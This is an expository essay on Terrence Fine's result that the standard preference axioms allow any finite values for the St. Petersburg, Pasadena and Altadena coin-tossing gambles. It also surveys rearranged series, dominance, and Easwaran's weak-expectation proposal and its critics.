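# Terrence Fine on valuing the Pasadena, Altadena and St. Petersburg gambles

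## The three gambles and why expected value does not price them

In *Evaluating the Pasadena, Altadena, and St Petersburg Gambles*, Terrence L. Fine (2008) showed that the standard axioms for rational preference allow any finite values for three coin-tossing gambles, the St. Petersburg, Pasadena and Altadena games. The axioms even allow a person to rank the Pasadena game above the Altadena game, which pays one dollar more however the coin falls.

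The result belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses when outcomes are uncertain. The usual rule is to rank gambles by expected value. A gamble (or game) is a list of possible payoffs with their probabilities, and its expected value is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of $5. With finitely many payoffs, the sum always exists and doesn't depend on the order of adding. The three games have infinitely many possible payoffs, so the sum may not exist or may change with the order.

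The St. Petersburg gamble, the oldest of the three, comes from a problem about dice that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in a letter of 1713. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Gabriel Cramer recast it with a coin in 1728, and it is named after the St. Petersburg journal in which Daniel Bernoulli discussed it in 1738. Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli both answered that an extra coin matters less to a person who already has many. This solves the original game, but the puzzle returns if the prizes grow fast enough to offset that effect. Modern authors therefore state the payoffs in utility, a number measuring how good an outcome is. Below, each dollar counts as one unit of utility.

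### The payoffs

In all three games, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The first heads comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ. The St. Petersburg game then pays 2ⁿ dollars. The Pasadena game pays 2ⁿ/n dollars if n is odd and costs the player 2ⁿ/n dollars if n is even. The Altadena game pays one dollar more than the Pasadena game for every n.

| First heads at toss | Probability | St. Petersburg | Pasadena | Altadena |
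|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 8/3 (about 2.67) | 11/3 (about 3.67) |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | −4 | −3 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | 32/5 (6.40) | 37/5 (7.40) |

In the St. Petersburg game each payoff doubles as its probability halves, so every product equals 1:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The total passes every finite number, so the rule recommends paying any finite price for a game in which the player has a three-in-four chance of winning $4 or less. That advice is strange but definite, because the total is infinite in whatever order the terms are added. Hájek and Nover (2006), in *Perplexing expectations*, also gave a reason for accepting it. Suppose the organisers end the game and pay nothing if no heads has come up by the tenth toss. The expected value is then 10. With a limit of eleven tosses it is 11, and so on. The full game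 never pays less than any of these shortened versions and sometimes pays more, so it must be worth more than any finite number.

For the Pasadena game the products are the terms of a series that mathematicians call the alternating harmonic series:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

The terms of the Pasadena game's expected value sum to the natural logarithm of 2 (ln 2, about 0.693) when added in the order of the tosses. Shortened versions of the game are worth 1, 0.5, and then about 0.83, 0.58 and 0.78, approaching ln 2 from alternate sides. But none of them gives a lower bound on the value of the full game, as the shortened St. Petersburg games did. Cutting the Pasadena game short removes penalties as well as prizes, so the full game does better than the short one in some outcomes and worse in others.

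### Same terms, different totals

The figure of 0.693 depends on the order of adding. Take the same terms, but after each positive term take two negative ones:

(1 − 1/2 − 1/4) + (1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8) + (1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12) + …

Every term of the original series appears here exactly once. The odd denominators carry the plus signs, and the even denominators, still in increasing order, carry the minus signs. In each bracket the second term is half the size of the first, so the first two together leave half of the first: 1 − 1/2 is 1/2, 1/3 − 1/6 is 1/6, 1/5 − 1/10 is 1/10. The sum therefore becomes

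(1/2 − 1/4) + (1/6 − 1/8) + (1/10 − 1/12) + … = ½ × (1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + …)

which is half of ln 2, about 0.347. Two positive terms to each negative one would have given one and a half times ln 2, about 1.04. With one positive term to every four negative ones the total is exactly zero, and with more negative terms than that in each round the game appears to be one that a player should pay to avoid.

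This is possible because the sum of the positive terms alone, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, grows past every limit, and so does the sum of the negative terms in the other direction. To reach a total of 1.5, for example, we add positive terms until the running total passes 1.5, which happens at 1 + 1/3 + 1/5, or about 1.53. We then subtract 1/2, which brings the total down to 1.03. The next five positive terms, 1/7 to 1/15, raise it to 1.52, subtracting 1/4 lowers it to 1.27, and the procedure continues without end. The remaining positive terms can always bring the total back above 1.5, and the remaining negative terms can always bring it back below. Because the terms shrink towards zero, the overshoots shrink too, and the total converges to 1.5. Bernhard Riemann proved in the nineteenth century that any series of this kind, called conditionally convergent, can be rearranged to reach any finite total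 or to run off to plus or minus infinity. Such a series converges in one order, but only because its positive and negative terms offset each other.

Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, give the general test. An infinite collection of numbers has a total independent of order if and only if its positive numbers or its negative numbers have a finite sum. The St. Petersburg game passes, with an infinite total, because it has no negative terms. The Pasadena game fails because its positive and negative terms both have infinite sums. The Altadena game also fails, since the extra dollar, weighted by the probabilities, adds only 1 and leaves both sums infinite. Adding the Altadena terms in the order of the tosses gives 1 + ln 2, about 1.693, but other orders can give any value.

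### Nover and Hájek's dropped cards

The Pasadena game has no expected value. Nover and Hájek (2004), who introduced the game in *Vexing expectations*, argued that this is a problem for decision theory.

In their argument, the organisers write each payoff on its own card, such as "If the first heads is on toss 1, we pay you $2." They drop the cards and pick them up in a different order. The player is rightly unconcerned, because the cards specify the game completely and still state the same payoffs under the same conditions, so the game is the same. But someone who computes the expected value by working down the pile now gets a different answer, and a suitable reordering could make the game look as attractive or as ruinous as anyone pleased. No order is more correct than another, so there is no fact about what the sum is, and the theory gives the game no value.

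Nover and Hájek complain that decision theory "goes silent when we want it to speak". The Pasadena game's probabilities are definite, every payoff is finite, and a person offered the game has to accept or decline. They judged it more paradoxical than the St. Petersburg game in several respects. The contrast between the two sums supports them on at least one, because an infinite expected value, though hard to believe, still implies that the player should pay any finite price.

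They also considered and rejected three solutions: privileging one order of summation, restricting decision theory to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and capping utility. The last two rule the game out. Only the first is an attempt to value the game as it stands, and someone soon defended it.

### Does the order of the tosses count?

Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations In Order*, argued that standard decision theory gives too many verdicts on the Pasadena game rather than none. It gives one for each ordering, and they conflict, because the theory is sensitive to order. Baker thought it should be. If he is right, the dropped cards lose much of their force, since a reshuffled pile is a different summation problem and can acceptably have a different answer. The obvious order to choose is that of the tosses, which gives ln 2. Baker considered only a game of his own, the Alternating St.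 Petersburg Game, a genuine paradox, since it has no value even under restrictions on the order. This can happen if the St. Petersburg payoffs alternate between prizes and penalties. The series is then 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, and its running total in toss order alternates between 1 and 0 without converging.

Nover and Hájek challenge the word "rightly". A player who cares only about payoffs and their chances finds everything relevant written on the cards, and the order of the cards is not written there. Baker's side can answer this much, because shuffling the cards does not change the order of the tosses, and toss 2 still comes before toss 3.

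But the game does not need that sequence in time. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2011), in *Value without Absolute Convergence*, describe a version in which the second toss comes half an hour after the first, the third a quarter of an hour after that, and so on, so that all the tosses fit within an hour. The player collects at the end of the second hour whatever the result, so the possible payoffs have no temporal order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replaces the St. Petersburg coin with a single dart thrown at a line, which hits the first half with probability 1/2, the next quarter with probability 1/4, and so on. The same method works for the Pasadena payoffs. The segments do lie from left to right, but the organisers could arrange them in any order. Anyone who values the coin game at ln 2 because of the order of the tosses has to explain what the dart game is worth, since it offers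 the same payoffs with the same probabilities. Jeremy Gwiazda (2014), in *Orderly Expectations*, likewise concluded that summing in the order set by a game's mechanism does not give the correct value.

That still leaves room for an order based on the probabilities and payoffs themselves rather than on time, which Lauwers and Vallentyne defend. In its simplest form, it starts with small prizes and penalties and widens the range equally in both directions. Reordering the cards doesn't affect this, because each card states the size of its payoff. In the Pasadena game the payoffs never decrease in size from one toss to the next, so the procedure follows the order of the tosses and gives ln 2. Their full proposal allows many other ways of widening the range, by probability as well as by payoff, and they prove that all of them give the same value for the Pasadena game.

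Lauwers and Vallentyne's own example shows that the agreement is fragile. They replace the Pasadena game's one-in-two chance of $2 with a one-in-four chance of $1.99 and a one-in-four chance of $2.01. They split the chance of winning 8/3 dollars into eight equal slices with payoffs very close to 8/3, the next prize into 128 slices, and so on, while leaving the penalties alone. Hardly anything has changed for the player. Adding by size of payoff still gives ln 2, but adding the most probable payoffs first now gives half of ln 2, because the slices are so improbable that the prizes enter the sum later. Lauwers and Vallentyne accept that the value of this altered game is partly indeterminate. A person who wants a single price for it needs some reason to rank size above probability, and the structure of the gamble does not supply one. In *Strong and weak expectations*, Kenny Easwaran (2008) looked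 for a reason in the average payoff of many repeated plays, which also points to ln 2.

### Altadena against Pasadena

The Pasadena game looks far easier to compare with the Altadena game than to price. If the same run of tosses settles both, the Altadena player is always a dollar better off. For example, if the first heads comes at toss 1, the Altadena player gets $3 and the Pasadena player $2. If it comes at toss 4, the Altadena player loses $3 and the Pasadena player $4. By the principle of dominance, a gamble that pays more than another in every possible case is better, so we can rank Altadena first without knowing what either game is worth.

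Expected value is undefined for both games, so it cannot show even that the Altadena game is better than the Pasadena game. Summing the two games' terms in different orders can make the Pasadena game look better: taking two positive terms for each negative one gives it a value of about 1.04, while taking one positive term for every sixteen negative ones gives the Altadena game about 0.31. Using the same order for both games restores a gap of exactly 1, whatever the order, provided the sums converge. This is a sensible requirement, and Mark Colyvan (2008), in *Relative Expectation Theory*, built a decision rule on comparing gambles case by case. But it is an addition to the usual rule, which values each gamble separately before comparing them. Wilkinson (2024), in *Flummoxing expectations*, still uses this pair of games as an example of expected utility theory failing to make an obvious comparison.

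Many writers, including Lauwers and Vallentyne, use a slightly stronger form of dominance, on which one gamble is better than another if it pays at least as much in every case and more in some. This form also ranks the St. Petersburg game above the Pasadena game, because both pay $2 if the first toss is heads and the St. Petersburg game pays more if the first heads comes later. It does not rank the St. Petersburg game against the Altadena game, because Altadena pays a dollar more if the first toss is heads.

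Fine's result shows that the preference axioms underlying the expected value formula do not guarantee the obvious rankings where the formula fails. As Hájek and Nover (2008) observe in *Complex Expectations*, a person can satisfy all the standard axioms and still value the Pasadena game above both the Altadena and St. Petersburg games.

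## Fine's argument that any finite values satisfy the axioms

Before Fine wrote, Hájek and Nover had acknowledged in *Perplexing expectations* that decision theory's preference axioms leave the value of the Pasadena game indeterminate, and they had suggested that further axioms might determine it. Mark Colyvan had argued in 2006 that the choice whether to play was an ill-posed problem. Fine responded to both papers. He held that the Pasadena and Altadena games are well defined, and that these two games and the St. Petersburg game can be given any finite values without changing a person's preferences among gambles with finite expected values.

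Easwaran, in *Strong and weak expectations*, restates the result for the Pasadena game as consistency with "a certain standard set of axioms". The result depends heavily on which axioms those are and what they leave out. The proof below is a reconstruction from the usual axioms, with its own examples, and Fine's proof may differ.

### The axioms and linear utility

The axioms are about mixtures of gambles. You mix two gambles X and Y in the proportion p by playing X with probability p and Y otherwise. For example, if you toss a fair coin and play the Pasadena game on heads but receive a sure $4 on tails, you are playing an even mixture of the two. A mixture is itself a gamble, with its own payoffs and probabilities.

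A person's preferences must be complete, so that for any two gambles the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They must also be transitive, so that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Completeness bears on Nover and Hájek's complaint about silence, because it requires a person to rank the Pasadena game against every other gamble, though the axioms do not fix where it ranks.

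Independence is the axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred. If X is better than Y, for example, then a 30 per cent chance of X and a 70 per cent chance of Z is better than a 30 per cent chance of Y and a 70 per cent chance of Z, whatever Z is. The converse holds too. Both mixtures include the same chance of Z, so the preference between them depends only on X and Y.

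The Archimedean axiom excludes infinite differences in value. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z must be better than Y and another must be worse. So no gamble can be so good or so bad that even the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

Preferences satisfy these conditions exactly when a linear utility represents them. This is a function U that gives every gamble a real number, with higher numbers for better gambles, and obeys the equation

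U(pX + (1 − p)Y) = p U(X) + (1 − p) U(Y).

O'Callaghan (2016), in *Measuring utility without mixing apples and oranges*, credits Herstein and Milnor with the general form of this theorem, for any collection of things that people can mix. Proving that the axioms guarantee a linear utility is difficult, but Fine's result needs only the converse, that preferences given by a linear utility U satisfy the axioms, which is easy to prove. The real numbers are completely and transitively ordered, so these preferences are too. Adding the same (1 − p)U(Z) to both sides of a comparison cannot reverse it, so independence holds. As p goes from 0 to 1, the value of a mixture of X and Z moves from U(Z) to U(X) through every value in between, so the Archimedean axiom holds.

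The theorem leaves the scale of utility open, as with temperature. Counting each dollar as one unit of utility fixes the scale, so a sure $4 has the value 4. Linearity then gives the expected value of every gamble with finitely many payoffs, because such a gamble is a mixture of sure amounts. But mixing sure amounts a finite number of times never produces a gamble with infinitely many payoffs. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, therefore separates what he calls Simple Expected Utility Theory, which covers finitely many payoffs, from the full theory, which applies the expected value formula more widely. Under Fine's claim, the formula still holds wherever it gives a finite answer, including for gambles with infinitely many payoffs, so the freedom to value the three games doesn't change the ordinary verdicts.

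### Why nothing ties the three games down

Sprenger and Heesen (2011), in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, define a gamble with a finite expected value as one whose payoffs, taken as absolute values and weighted by their probabilities, have a finite sum. Mixing two such gambles always gives another, and expected value is linear on this set, so an even mixture of a gamble worth 5 and a gamble worth 1 is worth 3. None of the three games belongs to the set, because in each the weighted winnings alone have an infinite sum.

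The games lie outside the set, but that alone doesn't mean their values can be chosen freely. For example, a ticket that gives an even chance of the Pasadena game or nothing also has no expected value, but linearity requires it to be worth half as much as the Pasadena game. Choosing the two values arbitrarily would usually violate independence. So the proof has to show that no such constraint links the values of the three games to each other or to those of the gambles whose values are already set by expected value.

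Every link of this kind comes from two mixtures that turn out to be the same gamble, with the same payoffs and the same probabilities. If such a coincidence constrained the three games, it would be possible to rearrange it into an equation of the form

a × St. Petersburg + b × Pasadena + c × Altadena = a combination of gambles with finite expected values,

where a, b and c are numbers, possibly negative, and at least one of them is not zero. Here the games stand for their lists of probabilities, and the equation adds and subtracts the probability that each list gives to each payoff.

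No such equation can hold, because the only payoff that any two of the games share is the $2 for heads on the first toss in St. Petersburg and Pasadena. The St. Petersburg game pays 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. After the first toss, the positive Pasadena payoffs are never whole numbers, because each is a power of 2 divided by an odd number greater than 1. The Altadena payoffs are all one dollar higher than the Pasadena payoffs, and none of them equals a payoff in either of the other games. So a negative weight on one game cannot cancel the large payoffs of another. If b is not zero, for example, the left side still contains the Pasadena payoffs from the second toss onwards. Their sizes, weighted by probability, add up to |b| times 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite, while the corresponding total on the right side is finite. The same reasoning excludes any non-zero a or c.

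It follows that when a gamble is built from the three games and gambles with finite expected values, the share of each game is unique. A person can therefore pick any three numbers as the values of the games and compute the value of the whole gamble by adding up the values of its parts, and the answer won't depend on how someone describes the gamble. The resulting U is linear, agrees with expected value wherever that is finite, and gives the three games the chosen numbers.

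Completeness also requires a place in the ranking for other gambles that lack a finite expected value, such as Baker's Alternating St. Petersburg Game. We can consider these one at a time. If a gamble is linked to those already valued, linearity fixes its value; if not, any number will do. There are far too many gambles to finish this way, so mathematicians appeal to the axiom of choice, which guarantees that a completed set of selections exists without supplying a rule for making them. Luc Lauwers discusses the limits of explicit construction in decision theory in *Why Decision Theory Remains Constructively Incomplete* (2016). The three games don't need the axiom, since their values and those of everything built from them come from simple addition. But nobody could write out in full a ranking that satisfies the axioms over all gambles.

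### Pasadena at 10, St. Petersburg at 3, Altadena at −5

Suppose someone values the Pasadena game at 10, the St. Petersburg game at 3 and the Altadena game at −5. An even mixture of the Pasadena game and a sure $4 is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4, or 7, and the same mixture with the Altadena game is worth −0.5. The person prefers Pasadena to Altadena and still does when each is mixed with the $4, as independence requires.

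The Archimedean axiom holds as well. The St. Petersburg game ranks between the other two, so the axiom requires that some mixture of Pasadena and Altadena be better than it and another be worse. The St. Petersburg game is worth 3, while a 60 per cent chance of Pasadena and a 40 per cent chance of Altadena is worth 4 and an even mixture is worth 2.5. The person is indifferent when the chance of Pasadena is 8/15, since the mixture is then also worth 3.

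None of these calculations reveals anything wrong, yet the person would swap an Altadena ticket for a Pasadena ticket on the same tosses and end up a dollar poorer however the coin fell.

The value of 10 means that the person is indifferent between playing the Pasadena game and receiving a sure $10, but it does not follow that the person would pay up to $10 to enter. Paying a $10 fee produces a new gamble in which every payoff is $10 lower, and the value of the original gamble does not determine the value of the new one. For gambles with a finite expected value, the equivalent sure amount and the highest acceptable fee are the same, since subtracting 10 from every payoff subtracts 10 from the expected value. The Altadena game is the Pasadena game with a negative entry fee of one dollar, and for the person in the example, that extra dollar lowers the value by 15.

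### Why independence does not deliver dominance

Independence does not exclude this ranking, even though the Altadena game improves on the Pasadena game toss by toss and independence requires each single improvement to count.

Take the first toss. The Pasadena game is an even mixture of a sure $2, which the player gets on heads, and the rest of the game, which the player faces after tails. Raising the $2 to $3 changes one half of the mixture and leaves the other alone. By independence the new game is better, and by linearity it is better by exactly ½ × (3 − 2), or 0.5. A person who values the Pasadena game at 10 has no choice but to value the improved game at 10.5. Raising the second payoff by a dollar as well adds a quarter, for a value of 10.75. With an extra dollar for each of the first N tosses, the value rises by

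1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ᴺ = 1 − 1/2ᴺ.

For N = 10 the rise is about 0.999, so the improved game is worth about 10.999. As N grows, the value approaches 11, which is what the Altadena game would be worth if the extra dollar counted in the ordinary way. But the Altadena game adds a dollar to every one of infinitely many payoffs, so no finite number of improvements reaches it. The axioms fix the value of each improved game but leave the value of the limit open. The Archimedean axiom, sometimes called a continuity axiom, does not settle it, because that axiom concerns mixtures of two fixed gambles as the proportions vary. Settling it would take a stronger continuity condition that applies to sequences of different gambles.

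The person who values the Altadena game at −5 values the game with ten improvements at 10.999. The two games are identical for the first ten tosses, so the whole difference in value must come from what happens after ten tails in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The person must therefore value the remainder of the Altadena game at 16,383 less than the remainder of the Pasadena game, even though Altadena pays a dollar more at every toss. After twenty tails, the difference must be 16,777,215. Independence can't correct this perverse preference because it never depends on a single payoff. However many tosses we consider, the preference depends on later, less probable outcomes, and the difference in value grows as fast as their probability shrinks.

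Altadena can be shown to be more attractive than Pasadena even when gambles are represented only as lists of payoffs and probabilities. Such lists leave out which run of tosses leads to which payoff, so they can't be used to check dominance case by case. But they do show that, whatever amount a player hopes to reach, Altadena offers at least as good a chance of reaching it, and for some amounts a better one. For instance, a player can reach 3 dollars on the first toss in Altadena but not in Pasadena. An axiom that favoured better chances of this kind would rank the games correctly without mentioning the coin. The trouble is that the standard axioms include no such condition for gambles with infinitely many payoffs.

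### Consistent valuations and reasonable ones

This kind of proof constructs a ranking that satisfies every axiom, and so shows that the axioms don't imply that the Altadena game is better than the Pasadena game. It doesn't give a reason to accept that ranking. Goodsell lists Fine among several writers who "endorse or explore" radical departures from orthodox principles, and a writer can give a consistency proof without endorsing the ranking it uses. Sprenger and Heesen call the freedom to value Pasadena above Altadena "arguably weird", while Hájek and Nover, in *Complex Expectations*, treat it as a reason to revise the theory.

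The St. Petersburg game gives a further reason for doubt, one that does not depend on an eccentric choice of numbers. The axioms rule out an infinite value for the game. Suppose that someone prefers the game to every sure amount. By independence, a one-in-1,000 chance of playing it, and otherwise nothing, is better than a one-in-1,000 chance of $2,000, which is worth $2. A one-in-a-million chance of playing is better than the same chance of $2 million, which is also worth $2. So every mixture of the game and nothing, however small the chance of playing, is better than a sure $1. But $1 lies between the game and nothing in the person's preferences, so the Archimedean axiom requires some mixture of the two to be worse than $1. The person therefore has to give the game a finite value, contrary to Hájek and Nover's argument from the shortened games.

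Assigning the St. Petersburg game any finite value also creates a problem. If the first toss is tails, the player faces the same game with every payoff doubled: $4 with probability 1/2, $8 with probability 1/4, and so on. The original game is thus an even mixture of a sure $2 and the doubled game. If the original is worth 3, then 3 = ½ × 2 + ½ × (value of the doubled game), so the doubled game is worth 4. The doubled game is in turn an even mixture of a sure $4 and a game with the payoffs doubled again, and the same pattern holds for each further doubling.

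| St. Petersburg payoffs multiplied by | Smallest possible payoff | Value that linearity requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 16 | 0 |
| 16 | 32 | −16 |

The person is indifferent between nothing and a game that always pays at least $16. Doubling the payoffs once more gives a game that pays at least $32, and the person would rather lose $15 than play it.

A higher starting value only postpones this. If the original game is worth v, the game after k doublings is worth 2ᵏ × (v − k), which is negative once k exceeds v, even though the smallest payoff keeps growing. Someone who values the St. Petersburg game at 1,000 reaches a negative value at the 1,001st doubling. So every valuation that satisfies the axioms over all gambles violates dominance for some of them, even if it values the Altadena game at exactly one unit more than the Pasadena game.

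This conflict does not arise in the classical theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, who set out axioms for preferences among gambles in 1944. As Goodsell describes their approach, there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, but no single gamble has payoffs of unboundedly large utility, so a person does not have to rank the St. Petersburg game or its multiples. If those gambles are included, keeping dominance means giving up at least one of the axioms that make a linear utility possible.

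## Easwaran's proposal to use the long-run average, and its critics

Kenny Easwaran accepted Fine's result and did not change the preference axioms. In *Strong and weak expectations* he suggested that the long-run payout of repeated plays limits what one play can reasonably be worth. This adds nothing for ordinary gambles, because their average payoff over many plays converges to the expected value. For the Pasadena game, the average converges to ln 2, about $0.69, but only in a weak sense.

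### Two kinds of convergence

Suppose someone plays a game repeatedly, with fresh tosses each time, and keeps a running average of the payoffs. The average converges strongly to a number if, with probability 1, it eventually comes as close to that number as anyone likes and stays there. It converges weakly if, after any sufficiently large number of plays fixed in advance, the average is very probably close to the number, though it need not stay close.

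The Pasadena average does not converge strongly. Berkes, Karatzas and Schachermayer (2026) point out in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Lacunary/Hereditary Laws of Large Numbers* that strong convergence for independent plays requires the absolute values of the payoffs to have a finite expected value. For the Pasadena game, that value is infinite. Easwaran proved that, with probability 1, the average eventually takes arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values.

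Single enormous payoffs cause these swings. A win of $100,000 on the thousandth play lifts the average by about $100. The chance that play number N wins more than 100N dollars shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(N log N), but these chances add up to infinity. So wins and losses large enough to shift the average by about $100 or more keep occurring, however long the player has been playing.

Payoffs large enough to disturb the average become so rare that after any particular large number of plays the average has very probably recovered from the last one. Easwaran proved that the average for the Pasadena game converges weakly to ln 2, but the convergence is slow. In a thousand plays there is about an 11 per cent chance of at least one payoff larger than $1,000 in size, which by itself moves the average by more than a dollar. The chance of a payoff larger than $1 million in a million plays,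 which would have the same effect, is about 6 per cent, and the corresponding chance for a trillion plays is about 3 per cent.

Easwaran's weak expectation is the number to which the average converges in this weaker sense. If Sₙ is the total payoff of n independent plays, the weak expectation is the number μ such that, for every margin δ > 0,

P(|Sₙ/n − μ| ≥ δ) → 0 as n → ∞.

If a game has a finite expected value, its weak expectation is the same number.

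### From many plays to one

Suppose the Pasadena game costs $0.80 a play and a player commits to a large, fixed number of plays. The average payoff will very probably be close to $0.69, the game's weak expectation, so the player will very probably lose about 11 cents a play. At $0.60 a play, the seller will very probably lose money instead. Easwaran concluded that a person also "ought to use the weak expectation as the guide to an individual play."

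Easwaran's proposal requires the player to commit to a number of plays in advance. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he observes that a player who can decide after each play whether to continue can almost certainly secure any profit, whatever the constant price. Even at $1,000 a play, the running average will eventually rise far enough above $1,000 to yield that profit. A seller who could choose when to stop would have the same advantage. With ordinary gambles, no stopping plan guarantees a profit at a price above the expected value. The case for ln 2 therefore depends on treating a fixed number of plays as the right test, and the best reason for doing so is that it favours neither side.

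The rule removes the oddities that Fine's valuations allowed. When the same tosses settle both games, every Altadena average is one dollar above the Pasadena average, so Altadena is worth one dollar more. An entry fee lowers every average by the amount of the fee, so the highest acceptable fee again equals the sure amount worth as much as the game. The rule also respects independence, because the weak expectation of a mixture of two games is the weighted average of their weak expectations. For example, an even mixture of the Pasadena game and a sure $4 is worth about $2.35. Easwaran's proposal thus selects one of the many valuations of Pasadena and Altadena that the axioms permit.

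### Which games have a weak expectation

Vallentyne and Lauwers set out two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a finite weak expectation. One is that the gamble's expected value, calculated with every payoff larger than t in size replaced by zero, must converge as t grows. The number it converges to is the weak expectation.

The other is a tail condition, which requires that t multiplied by the probability of a payoff larger than t in size go to zero as t grows. If t equals the number of plays, this product is the expected number of payoffs that are each large enough to move the average by more than a dollar. If the product doesn't go to zero, neither does the chance of getting such a payoff as the number of plays grows.

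The Pasadena game meets both conditions. If t is just below 2ᵏ/k, the payoff is larger than t in size when the first heads comes at toss k or later, which has probability 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. The product of t and this probability is then just under 2/k, its peak before t reaches 2ᵏ/k and the probability drops. These peaks go to zero as k grows, so the product does too. For example, the payoff at toss 10 has a size of $102.40, and the chance of a payoff at least that large is 1 in 512, so the product is about 0.2. As t rises, the truncated average includes the payoffs in the order of the tosses, so it approaches ln 2.

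The Altadena game's extra dollar does not affect the tail in the limit and adds 1 to the limit of the truncated averages, so the game's weak expectation is 1 + ln 2.

The St. Petersburg game fails both conditions. The probability of winning more than 2ᵏ dollars is 1/2ᵏ, so the product is 1 at each power of 2 and rises to nearly 2 in between. The truncated averages are 1, 2, 3 and so on. Vallentyne and Lauwers extend the rule to such games by allowing infinite weak expectations. Over enough plays, the St. Petersburg average very probably exceeds any given finite number, so they count the game as better than any finite sum, which violates the Archimedean axiom.

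Paul Bartha's Arroyo game closely resembles the Pasadena game but has no weak expectation. It pays (−1)ⁿ⁺¹(n + 1) dollars with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

| n | Arroyo probability | Arroyo payoff | Arroyo product | Pasadena product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | −3 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/20 | −5 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

The products of probability and payoff are the same in both games, so the Arroyo game's truncated averages also approach ln 2. But its large payoffs are much more probable. The chance of a payoff larger than N in size is exactly 1/N for every whole number N from 2 upwards, so N times this chance is always 1 and the tail condition fails. When N is large, the chance of at least one payoff larger than N dollars in size in N plays is about 63 per cent. According to a theorem stated by Berkes and colleagues,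 which goes back to Kolmogorov and Feller, the average of such a game doesn't stay close even to a target that changes with the number of plays.

Bartha (2016), in *Making Do Without Expectations*, concluded that decision theory still has gaps after it adopts weak expectations. Easwaran had already said that the proposal would not cover every game. The lack of a verdict on Arroyo doesn't make the verdict on Pasadena wrong, but it does mean that weak expectations can't fully answer Nover and Hájek's complaint. Weak expectations also don't help when there is no gamble to repeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives Martin Peterson's example of an infinite population whose members have utilities 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. The total utility depends on the order in which they are added.

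### Principal values

In *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (2014), Easwaran turned to principal values, which cover more games. A principal value, in the usual mathematical sense, is the limit of averages truncated at the same distance above and below zero. It can exist even when the tail condition fails, so the Arroyo game has a principal value of ln 2.

Easwaran argued that because utility has no natural zero or unit, adding a constant to every payoff ought to add the same constant to a gamble's value. Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, notes that this is a substantial further principle and does not follow merely from the lack of a natural zero and unit. Principal values don't always satisfy it, because they truncate around zero. For example, a symmetric version of the St. Petersburg game that pays 4 or −4 with probability 1/4 each, 8 or −8 with probability 1/8 each, and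 so on, has a principal value of 0. Adding a dollar to every payoff makes each penalty slightly smaller in size than the matching prize. As t grows, the truncated average includes each penalty just before the matching prize, so it swings between about 0 and about 1 without converging.

Principal values also can't be defended by the argument from repeated play. If someone pays $0.80 for each Arroyo game, the probability that they end up behind does not approach 1 as they play more games, so the price of ln 2 needs another defence. Goodsell derives ln 2 for the Pasadena game by adding symmetry principles to orthodox axioms such as independence. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* builds on Easwaran's 2014 paper to develop a theory that compares gambles by their differences.

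### How much the long run reveals about one play

Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, used a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation can be a very poor measure of the value of one play, and concluded that nobody should price a single play by it without considering further information.

Vallentyne and Lauwers modify the Pasadena game differently, raising every prize by 1 per cent and leaving the penalties alone. This adds 0.01 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …) to the truncated averages. Because that series has an infinite sum, the weak expectation rises from ln 2 to infinity, and their rule ranks the new game above every finite amount.

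But the series grows extremely slowly. At a truncation limit of $1 million, the relevant limit for a million plays, the larger prizes add only about two cents. For them to add a whole dollar, the number of plays would have to exceed 2 to the power 10⁸⁶. A person who pays $2 for each of a million plays will very probably lose money, even though $2 is a bargain according to the weak expectation.

A defender can reply that ordinary expected values need not resemble the typical payoff either. By the usual rule, a one-in-a-million chance of $10 million is worth $10, though the ticket almost always pays nothing. This is a reasonable reply, but the usual rule has independent support, because the axioms fix the value of that ticket. The case for weak expectations comes entirely from repeated play, and it is much weaker if it requires more plays than anyone could ever complete.

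Vallentyne and Lauwers disagree about the rule. Vallentyne finds it compelling, while Lauwers accepts it for one-stage lotteries but not for compound ones, in which the prizes are further lotteries. Even the Pasadena game becomes awkward when someone divides it into stages. Suppose the organisers toss the coin in private and first announce only which group the deciding toss belongs to: tosses 1, 2 and 4, or tosses 3, 6 and 8, or tosses 5, 10 and 12, and so on. After the announcement only three payoffs are possible, so the rest of the game has an ordinary expected value, about $0.31 for the first group, $0.29 for the second and $0.51 for the third. Because none of the groups' values is negative, their sum, weighted by the groups' probabilities, is the same in any order. It is half of ln 2, or about $0.35.

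So a person who follows Easwaran's rule will pay up to $0.69 for a ticket, although the expected value of what the ticket will be worth after the announcement is $0.35. This does not violate the independence axiom, because the axiom covers mixtures of finitely many gambles and there are infinitely many groups. A player who commits to enough plays will also very probably average close to $0.69 with or without the announcements. Still, it is uncomfortable that the prices given by the rule depend on whether someone has grouped the outcomes.

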